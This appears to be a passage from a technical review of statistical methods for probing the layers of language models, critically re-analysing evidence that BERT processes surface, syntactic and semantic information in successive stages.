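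Rahimimovassagh and colleagues applied Holm's procedure separately to four families of 11, 22, 22 and 2 tests. Each family has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance for the whole study can approach 20%. With all 57 tests in one family, the prediction gain for four-layer networks with independent tokens (p = 0.002) would not have been significant, because its threshold would have been about 0.001. The strongest results would still have been significant. For example, in the plain network, three or four layers recovered three-way interactions better than two layers did for all 20 seeds, which gives the smallest p-value the test allows.

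The two tests in this family are the same test counted twice. They compare interaction tokens with two other kinds of token, to check whether interaction tokens make pairwise interactions easier to decode. By design, neither of the other two kinds can represent pairs, so a probe scores exactly the same on both. The p-value is so small that the double counting makes no difference.

Probes recovered four-way interactions better from the deeper plain networks, and the improvement was statistically significant, but R² remained below zero, so the probes still did worse than always guessing the average. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues acknowledge this, and they attribute the improvements to depth and size together because the deeper networks also have more parameters.

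They reported everything else descriptively. Their tables contain 180 probe scores for the various networks, layers and orders of interaction, and they ran no tests on the scores from intermediate layers. The plan is in an archive with checksums, which can show that the files have not changed since. A dated public registration would also show when the plan was written. The 20 seeds vary only the training of the networks, and all the results come from one protein, with the probe data split once.

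### The case for fewer tests

Most claims about layer profiles don't require all 78 pairs. If the claim is that part of speech is easier to decode in the middle of BERT than at the end, one number per checkpoint can express it. A planned contrast is a weighted sum of the layer accuracies,

$$C_i = \sum_{l} w_l\, a_{i,l}, \qquad \sum_l w_l = 0$$

where a_{i,l} is the accuracy of checkpoint i at layer l and the researcher fixes the weights w_l before seeing any scores. Giving layers 5 to 8 a weight of 1/4 and layers 9 to 12 a weight of −1/4 compares the average of the middle layers with the average of the last ones. If the contrasts in six checkpoints were 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 points, the sign-flip test would give p = 0.03 with no correction. Averaging four layers on each side also halves the part of the standard error that comes from independent noise in the probes.

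A trend can be tested the same way. The researcher fits a slope to each checkpoint's profile and tests the slopes, so the number of observations is the number of checkpoints. Correlations like those in the citation study could also serve as summaries if one were computed for each of several networks.

Acharya and colleagues use this approach to test whether a question in the prompt helps probes more in larger models. They measured how much better a probe reads a property of a word after a prompt that asks about it than after a neutral sentence. In the last half of the layers, this advantage grew with model size for all four tasks, and the growth remained significant after Holm's correction across the tasks. In the first quarter, it did not grow detectably (p ≥ 0.42). The analysis thus tests two bands of layers instead of 12 separate layers, and each of the 16 models contributes one value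 per task. Acharya and colleagues note that the models belong to seven related families and so are not independent, but they find slopes of the same size within families.

They don't count the exact depth at which the late signal starts as a finding, because only one of four tests was significant and probing 12 layers locates a change only to within about 8% of the network's depth. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) does something similar in part of its analysis, dividing each model's layers into five depth bins, which gives 10 pairs to compare instead of the 300 that 25 levels would give.

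A planned contrast can miss patterns it wasn't designed to detect. For example, a straight-line trend has a slope of zero on a profile that rises and falls symmetrically. Fitted to the three ELMo layers (93.7%, 97.5% and 97.3%), it gives a gain of 1.8 points per layer and no sign of a peak. The contrast therefore has to match the claim. A claim about the order of several tasks, such as the claim that BERT processes language in stages, needs a contrast between tasks.

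A researcher with no prediction can look for one in part of the data and test it in the rest. With ten Pythia runs, for example, four could be used to find a promising contrast and six to test it. Six runs can be enough for a single test, whereas testing all 78 pairs on ten runs could not produce a significant result under Holm's procedure. The full profile, with one curve per checkpoint, still belongs in the paper as a description.

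## A disputed case: does BERT process language in layered stages?

The best-known claim about layers in language models is that BERT processes language in stages. On this view, its lower layers hold surface facts such as which words a sentence contains, its middle layers hold syntax (grammatical structure) and its upper layers hold semantics (meaning). Researchers call this order the classical pipeline because older language software often tagged parts of speech first, then parsed sentences, then interpreted them. The claim rests mainly on two papers from 2019. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) still presents the claim as established background.

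### What the two studies measured

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, probed one checkpoint of BERT-Base, which has 12 layers. They represented each sentence by the activations of the marker token that BERT puts at the start of every input. They trained classifiers on each layer for ten tasks from SentEval, a public set of probing datasets. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, according to *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), which uses the same datasets.

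The table gives their accuracies in percent. The last column lists every layer within 0.5 points of the best. If two probes disagree on 3% of 10,000 test sentences, 0.5 points is about the smallest gap that a paired test would detect with 80% power.

| Task | Level | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 | Layers within 0.5 points of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 | 2, 3 |
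| Which word the sentence contains | Surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 | 4 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 | 6 |
| Sequence of main phrases | Syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 | 7, 8 |
| Two neighboring words swapped | Syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 | 9 to 11 |
| Tense of the main clause | Semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 | 5 to 12 |
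| Subject singular or plural | Semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 | 6, 9 |
| Object singular or plural | Semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 | 6, 7, 9 |
| A noun or verb replaced at random | Semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 | 12 |
| Two joined clauses swapped | Semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 | 9, 10 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT's layers capture surface, syntactic and semantic information in that order. They report no repeated runs for these probes, though they averaged over five random initializations in a separate experiment on whether tree structures can approximate BERT's activations.

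Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested the 24-layer BERT-Large on eight tasks and found the same general order of tasks in BERT-Base. Their probe reads only the activations of the words it labels, such as one word for part of speech or two phrases for coreference. Like the probe in the PolyPythias study, it takes a weighted average over layers and learns the weights during training. They summarized each task in two ways.

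The center of gravity is the average layer number, weighted by how much the probe relies on each layer. For the expected layer, they trained a series of probes, where probe ℓ can use layers 0 to ℓ, and recorded how much the score S improved with each added layer:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,(S_\ell - S_{\ell-1})}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (S_\ell - S_{\ell-1})}$$

A low value means that most of the improvement over layer 0 comes in early layers. Part of speech had the lowest value, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Tenney and colleagues computed the scores on development data and do not report repeating the experiment with different seeds.

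"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" is more cautious than many later summaries of it. It calls the study exploratory and reports that semantic information tends to be spread over the whole network, and that individual sentences often break the layered order. In a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and relabelled it as an organization only after they identified its semantic role.

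### Re-analyzing the best layers

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested both results statistically. For the first, they numbered surface tasks 1, syntactic tasks 2 and semantic tasks 3, and correlated these numbers with each task's best layer. They used Kendall's τ, which compares the number of task pairs in the claimed order with the number in the reverse order and adjusts for ties. The correlation was 0.596 for all ten tasks but 0.269 without the two surface tasks.

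The pair counts explain the drop. Every surface task peaks before all the syntactic and semantic tasks, so all 16 of those pairs are in the claimed order. Of the 15 pairs that combine a syntactic and a semantic task, the semantic task peaks later in eight, earlier in three and at the same layer in four. Of the 56 ways to label three of these eight tasks syntactic and the rest semantic, 20 produce an order at least as favorable to the claim (one-sided p = 0.36).

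This doesn't show that there is no order. With three tasks against five, a perfect order would give a one-sided p-value of 1/56, or 0.018, so a much weaker order could not have been significant. The correlation also can't reach 1, because tasks at the same level are tied. For eight tasks in perfect order with eight different best layers, it would be 0.73.

The best layer for each task is uncertain. For six of the eight syntactic and semantic tasks, at least one other layer scores within 0.5 points of the best. Niu and colleagues use tense as their example because its accuracy varies by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11. The accuracies at those two layers are 89.8% and 89.9%, a difference of about ten test sentences. On a test set of this size, the standard error of a single accuracy near 90% is 0.3 points, not counting variation from the probe seed.

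Niu and colleagues also tried assigning each task to a different layer, choosing the assignment with the highest product of accuracies. The correlations fell to 0.455 and 0.049. This method is even more sensitive to small gaps in accuracy. It puts tense at layer 5, where accuracy is 0.5 points below the peak, which places a "semantic" task before all the syntactic ones.

Which tasks are labelled semantic matters at least as much as the noise. A reviewer questioned whether tense, subject number and object number are semantic, since they are arguably grammatical, and Niu and colleagues agreed. If these three tasks count as syntactic, no pair is in the wrong order and τ rises from 0.27 to 0.60. But that leaves only two semantic tasks, and 3 of the 28 ways to choose two tasks out of eight give an order as good (p = 0.11). Relabelling the tasks after seeing the results is not a fair test of the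 claim, but it shows that the dispute is partly about what counts as semantic.

### Re-analyzing the expected layer

For the second study, Niu and colleagues correlated the eight tasks' positions in the pipeline with each of the two summaries. The correlation was r = 0.319 (p = 0.44) for the center of gravity and r = 0.933 (p = 0.0005) for the expected layer. With only eight tasks, the approximate 95% intervals are −0.50 to 0.84 and 0.67 to 0.99, respectively. The center of gravity therefore provides almost no evidence for or against the claimed order, while the expected layer clearly supports it for these tasks.

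Niu and colleagues object that the expected layer does not measure location in the network. The improvement per layer peaks in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. A task gets a high expected layer mainly because its remaining improvement is spread over many later layers. If the improvement were even across 24 layers, the expected layer would be 12.5, although no layer would matter more than another. Consistent with this, the unevenness of the improvement correlated with pipeline position at −0.869 (p = 0.005), almost as strongly as the expected layer did. The data would fit a network in which surface, syntactic and semantic information all exist at every depth, with semantic information spread more evenly.

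They also call weighting improvements by layer number a fallacy, because layer numbers only give an order. This objection is weaker, since a layer number counts processing steps, and an average of those counts is meaningful even if some steps change the activations more than others. Their own correlations treat positions in the pipeline as evenly spaced numbers, which is harder to justify.

The expected layer is also sensitive to noise in one particular probe. The sums in its formula can be rearranged to give

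$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} (S_L - S_\ell)}{S_L - S_0}$$

so the score of the last probe, S_L, appears in every term. Suppose a task improves by 5 points over 24 layers and has an expected layer of 10. If the last probe scores 0.2 points higher because of a different seed, the expected layer rises to about 10.5. For a task that improves by 20 points, it rises to only 10.1. Tenney and colleagues saw scores drop in the last one or two layers and attributed this to overfitting, so the last probe is not an especially reliable reference point. Random noise would more often blur the order of the tasks than create it, so it probably doesn't explain a correlation of 0.933. It does make small differences between neighboring tasks hard to interpret without repeated seeds.

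### Sentence length as an alternative explanation

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the 2019 findings on BERT-Base but disputed their interpretation. Some tasks require the probe to connect words that are far apart, which may take BERT more layers regardless of the task. The paper defines context length as the distance between the first and last word involved in a prediction. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, including longer examples raised the expected layer.

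The order of two tasks can reverse when their examples have different mixes of lengths. Suppose task A has an expected layer of 3 for short examples and 7 for long ones, and task B has 4 and 8, so A comes first at both lengths. If 90% of A's examples are long and 90% of B's are short, the averages are 6.6 for A and 4.4 for B. Slobodkin and colleagues found this pattern for dependencies and named entities, where dependencies had the lower expected layer in every length range but could appear higher overall. For this pair, comparing examples of equal length supports the classical order, in which parsing comes before recognizing names.

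They could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths separately for each task. Many of the 196 need extreme mixes that no ordinary dataset would have. Their more realistic comparison gave two tasks the same distribution of lengths. The gap between the tasks' expected layers grew by as much as 1.24 layers for one pair and shrank by 0.73 layers, or 86%, for another. They report no repeated seeds in the main text, so some of the variation between length ranges could be noise from small groups of examples.

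Jawahar and colleagues had already found a similar effect within a single task. They tested whether each layer's activations can be used to predict if a verb should be singular or plural. With no misleading nouns between the subject and the verb, accuracy was 90.9% at layer 1 and peaked at layer 8. With four, it was 20.0% at layer 1 and peaked at layer 9. Because the task was the same, the later peak reflects the harder sentences.

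### GridLoc and its 600 results per task

Niu and colleagues built a new probe, GridLoc, to study variation that the 2019 papers could not show. It works in three steps:

1. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads the activations of all the tokens and assigns each token an attention weight. The probe uses these weights to average the tokens into one vector per layer.
2. A second set of attention weights combines the layer vectors into one. These weights depend on the sentence, whereas the 2019 probe used one set for all sentences.
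3. A classifier predicts the label from the combined vector.

The probe relies most on the layer with the largest weight. Niu and colleagues ran GridLoc on the same ten tasks and the same kind of BERT-Base checkpoint, with 20 probe seeds and 30 passes through the training data (epochs) per seed. They correlated the most-attended layer from each of the 600 combinations of seed and epoch with the claimed order. The correlation was 0.503 for all tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

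This result has 600 data points per task, which they say makes it more robust, but the points are pseudo-replicated. The 30 epochs of one run are successive stages of the same probe, so each task has at most 20 independent runs. Even those runs don't add information about the order of the tasks, because all of a task's points share one label. More seeds give a better estimate of each task's typical layer, but they don't add tasks, so the correlation without the surface tasks still compares three syntactic tasks with five semantic ones.

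Including every epoch probably also lowers the correlation. In the run that Niu and colleagues plot, the attention weights didn't settle until about epoch 15, so roughly half of that run's points come from a probe that was still changing. The 0.134 is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 0.269.

The probe's choice of layer does vary with the seed. On the task with swapped words, Niu and colleagues found that the most-attended layer had a standard deviation across test sentences of 2.16 layers with seed 0 and 0.78 with seed 1. Layer 12 was also the most-attended layer for many sentences with seed 0, but not with seed 1. This task had the second-largest standard deviation of the ten. Niu and colleagues write that the standard deviation was at least one layer in all but two tasks, but their table shows four tasks below one, the lowest at 0.58.

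But attention weights can vary across probe seeds even when the layer profile is stable, because they do not measure accuracy. If layers 8 and 9 contain the same information, a probe can rely on either without losing accuracy, and its seed may determine which one it uses. Niu and colleagues argue that attention cannot overfit because it is not the target of the optimization, and they prefer it for that reason. But training adjusts the attention weights to reduce the same loss as the rest of the probe, so they can overfit too. The recurrent network can also combine information across words, which makes it less clear what BERT had already computed.

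GridLoc's token weights were much more consistent than its layer weights. For most tasks, the probe focused on the same token at every layer, usually one that makes linguistic sense, such as the main verb for tense. The exception was tree depth, where the probe focused on prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and on nouns at layer 7.3. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against the pipeline, because words at a single level of analysis are associated with different layers. The pattern could well be real, but they calculated its p-values, which are below 10⁻³²³, as if tokens from the same sentence were independent.

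All 20 seeds are probe seeds on a single pretrained network, so the study can't show whether another BERT would have the same profile. Testing this on the 25 MultiBERTs would take 3,000 probes, one for each task, layer and checkpoint, and a planned contrast such as the average depth of the semantic tasks minus that of the syntactic tasks. Supporting a claim about syntax and semantics in general would also require more tasks.

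### Which parts of the claim survive

Surface information does peak early in BERT-Base. Accuracy for sentence length falls by 27 points between layer 3 and layer 12, far more than test sampling or the choice of probe seed could plausibly cause. Jawahar and colleagues also probed an untrained copy of the network, where accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% at every layer, so the decline results from training.

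The decline that Li and Subramani found in accuracy at identifying a word's base form extends this to newer models. They trained their probes on one data split. They also report no repeated seeds, which matters for their probe with a hidden layer but not for their linear one. Six of their 25 models are further-trained versions of others in the set, which leaves 19 separate pretraining runs. The decline appears in so many runs that it is unlikely to depend on one pretraining seed, although its size varied greatly. In English, accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large but stayed comparatively high in Pythia-6.9B.

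The order of syntax and semantics has much weaker support, partly because it depends on which token the probe reads. In BERT-Base, accuracy for tense rose from 82.2% at layer 1 to 89.5% at layer 5 when the probe read the opening marker. Li and Subramani's flat profile for inflection, which includes tense, came from reading the inflected word itself. The two tasks differ in other ways, but accuracy at the marker may rise because information from the verb takes some layers to reach it, not because the network needs those layers to compute tense. Jawahar and colleagues report a related result for phrase type (such as noun phrase or verb phrase), which is a syntactic property. When they clustered the activations of the phrases' own words, the clusters matched the phrase types best at layer 1 and much less well from layer 6 on.

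Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared sentences without training probes. They studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, and a second set of paraphrase pairs. Their similarity score is 1 if, whenever two sentences in one half of the pairs are nearest neighbors, their partners in the other half are too, and 0 if the two halves are unrelated.

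Sentences with matching syntax had a similarity above 0.7 at every layer when Acevedo and colleagues kept the last six tokens separate, and above 0.4 when they averaged them. Paraphrases had low similarity in the early layers and high similarity from the central layers almost to the end. The researchers say this partially confirms the pipeline. Meaning emerges later than syntax in their results, but syntax stays available throughout, so the network does not finish processing syntax before it begins processing meaning.

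Their error bands show one standard deviation across five random halves of the data. For a simple average, this spread is about equal to the standard error of the full-sample result, so a 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide as the band. Their score is not a simple average, and many pairs share a grammatical template, so the true uncertainty may be larger. The bands also don't measure variation across pretraining seeds. The results were qualitatively the same in two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, so they are less likely to be an accident of one training run.

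The strongest version of the claim, that networks have separate stages with boundaries between them, has the least support. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, argue that all eight Llama and Qwen models they studied have two boundaries, which divide the layers into local, intermediate and global stages. They located the boundaries where the similarity of the activations, the scores of seven linguistic probes and the attention patterns changed most between neighboring layers. They resampled the data 1,000 times to get confidence intervals.

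In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the estimated boundaries are at layers 10 and 23, and both intervals are 22 layers wide. Only one of the eight models, Qwen1.5-14B, has narrow intervals. In the other seven, the widths of the two intervals add up to more than the number of layers, so the intervals must overlap. Zhang and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to gradual transitions in the networks and not to a failure of the method. But if the transitions are that gradual, the data don't locate a boundary, and the claim that Llama's boundaries stay in nearly the same relative position across model sizes rests on point estimates that could each move by many layers. Their comparison with randomly placed boundaries used only 20 trials, which they acknowledge is too few to be conclusive.
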